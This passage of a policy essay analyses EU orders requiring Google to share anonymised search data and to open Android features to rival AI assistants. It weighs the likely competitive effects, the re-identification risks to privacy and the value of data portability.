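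Google has to start sharing data in January 2027, but it does not yet have to share data from Gemini. The Commission considers Gemini a route into Google Search but has left the terms for sharing its data to later talks. From AI Mode, rivals will get only the first query in each conversation, so they will see Ana's question about the leak but not her complaint that the first answer was wrong.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) called the Commission's draft an "important first step" but asked for changes to the scope of the data and its anonymisation. DuckDuckGo, which hopes to compete with Google, objects that rivals must undergo external audits while Google's own figures on costs and filtering are not externally audited (Rijo, 2026). The Commission can audit the costs itself, but the complaint is reasonable because the first offer failed partly over price and filtering.

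Google has appealed both July decisions to the EU's General Court on privacy and security grounds, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*.

### Whether the data will make a difference

In a simulation by Allcott and colleagues, giving Google's data to Bing did not change Google's market share. This suggests that Europe's considerable effort to make Google share its data will achieve very little.

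The Commission can still reasonably expect an effect on AI assistants. People would have to switch from Google to Bing to benefit from Bing's better results, but millions of Europeans already use ChatGPT. If licensed data helps ChatGPT find the right repair guide, they get a better answer without switching services.

The data also shows which pages Google's users see and click, so a rival can find useful pages missing from its own index. This could improve assistants, perhaps most on rare questions, and make them less dependent on renting search results from Microsoft or Google. The Bing estimate leaves out this benefit.

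There are also good reasons to doubt that the effect will be large. Because the data is at least a week old, it can't help with today's news, which is one of the main things an assistant searches the web for. An assistant also probably depends less on ranking than a person does. ChatGPT already receives more search-like queries than Bing, so it has less to gain than a small rival.

The Commission and the economists could both be right if the data improves rival assistants' answers but doesn't change Google's share of searches. A licensee could check whether the answers improve by running a blind test like the one suggested for Gemini, comparing its assistant with and without the new data on a few thousand questions, including many rare ones. If the raters saw no difference, the economists' doubts would extend to AI. If the answers to rare questions were clearly better, the Commission's case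 for grounding would be much stronger, even if nobody had left Google.

Market shares will be harder to interpret. From January to July 2027, the data order will be in force but the Android order will not, so any gains by rival assistants can't come from the Android order. But six months may be too short to build an index, and after July researchers won't easily separate the effects of the two orders. The Commission has to evaluate the data order by July 2028, and it could ask licensees for their test results, which would be more informative than market shares.

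### Opening Android phones

The Android order covers 11 features, according to The News International's *Google ordered to open search data to AI rivals under EU rules* (2026). They include the voice, app and location functions described earlier and, according to the European Commission, suggesting replies in chat apps. Rival assistants should get access from July 2027.

The order could affect competition more than the data order does, because a better model can't make up for missing access to the phone. But nobody has tested how many people choose an assistant for these features. The order also doesn't change which assistant comes installed on the phone, so people who never consider alternatives may keep using Gemini even when a rival can do everything it does.

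Google argues that the order would weaken Android's security, while the Commission says it includes strong safeguards. Both could be right, since safeguards that stop most malicious apps would still leave more ways to attack Android than a closed system would.

### More data for rivals, less privacy for users

This problem is worse for search data, because the queries most useful to a small rival are often the ones most likely to identify someone. Thousands of people search for "weather", so the query reveals nothing about any of them, but a rival gains little from it. A search that combines a rare illness with a small village might come from only one person, and a rival's search engine may be unable to answer it.

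People are easier to identify when several of their searches can be linked. In 2006 the internet company AOL published search logs in which numbers replaced users' names. One user had searched for numb fingers, single men, a local landscaper, people with a particular surname and a named housing development. Together, these searches revealed her identity. The Commission therefore allows Google to link at most three related queries and requires that account details and exact times be removed. Each user must also be in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, language and type of device.

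Google says its engineers took less than two hours to identify several people from the Commission's draft version. The Commission answers that the engineers chose the easiest cases and worked without the security controls that licensees must use. The final rules also require groups larger than the draft's minimum of 50. But Google's test still matters even if an attacker couldn't identify most people, because identifying a few is serious if it reveals that one of them is pregnant.

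The Commission's own evidence is reassuring but limited. Its experts used a language model to guess which queries came from the same person. For queries on similar topics in a group of 1,000, the model was right as little as 10% of the time. It did little better than chance on unrelated queries, and the AOL user was exposed by linking unrelated queries. But for very similar queries in a group of 5,000, it was right about 50% of the time. The experts also examined the five most sensitive of 30,000 possible sets of linked queries and could not directly identify anyone, but five is a very small sample.

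Google proposed replacing each rare query with the most similar common one. This protects people better but can remove the information a rival needs. In the Commission's example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow", which no longer shows that the person wanted a bus.

The legal dispute is about whether a contract can help make data anonymous. Google argues that data must be anonymous before it leaves the company, and that a promise not to identify people isn't enough if the data would still make that possible. The Commission relies on technical changes to make identification unlikely, and on contracts and audits to reduce the remaining risk to an insignificant level. If the General Court accepts Google's view, the Commission may have to go back to rules that remove most of the rare queries, and rivals may lose interest again.

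Even perfect anonymisation would not remove the data externality, because a rival could still learn how people like Ana behave. The ban on advertising profiles is meant to prevent the most obvious misuse of that knowledge, but its effectiveness depends entirely on the auditors.

### Portability

Portability avoids part of this conflict, because Ana decides whether her data moves. But it can help competition only where people stay with a service to keep data they could take with them. In search, Allcott and colleagues estimated the cost of switching at almost nothing, so letting people download their search history would change few people's choices. On a messaging app, Ana stays because her friends are there, and exporting her old messages would not bring her friends along.

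Portability is most promising for AI assistants, since the technical tests described earlier suggest that Ana could move much of what an assistant remembers about her. There is still no evidence that portability makes people more likely to switch assistants, and it can't help anyone who never considers switching. It also reduces other people's privacy. If Ana gives a new assistant ten years of email, it receives her friends' messages too, without their consent.

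### Which harm the remedy is for

Privacy law can weaken a data advantage by reducing the leader's data, rather than by giving rivals more, as data sharing does. Google trains its Navboost ranking system on 13 months of searches and Bing keeps 24 months, but Google gathers searches about sixteen times as fast. If a law limited both firms to one month, Google would have about sixteen times as much data as Bing. On the Bing curve, Google would lose about 2 percentage points of clicks and Bing slightly more, so the law would protect privacy without helping competition.

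If the limit applied only to Google, Google would have the equivalent of 16 months of Bing's data, less than the 24 months Bing keeps. That would protect most people's privacy and remove Google's advantage in data volume, but slightly worsen results for nine searches in ten. Data sharing would leave Google's results unchanged and improve its rivals', but more companies would hold everyone's searches.

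A regulator that mainly wants stronger rivals should therefore prefer data sharing, with as many rare queries included as is safe. One that mainly worries about what companies can infer about people should prefer limits on data collection and storage, and accept somewhat worse products.

Some data sharing can help competition with little loss of privacy. Mehta's order also gives rivals information about Google's index. A list of web pages reveals much less about users than a list of their queries does, and it could still help a small search engine find the one page that explains why someone's dishwasher leaks.
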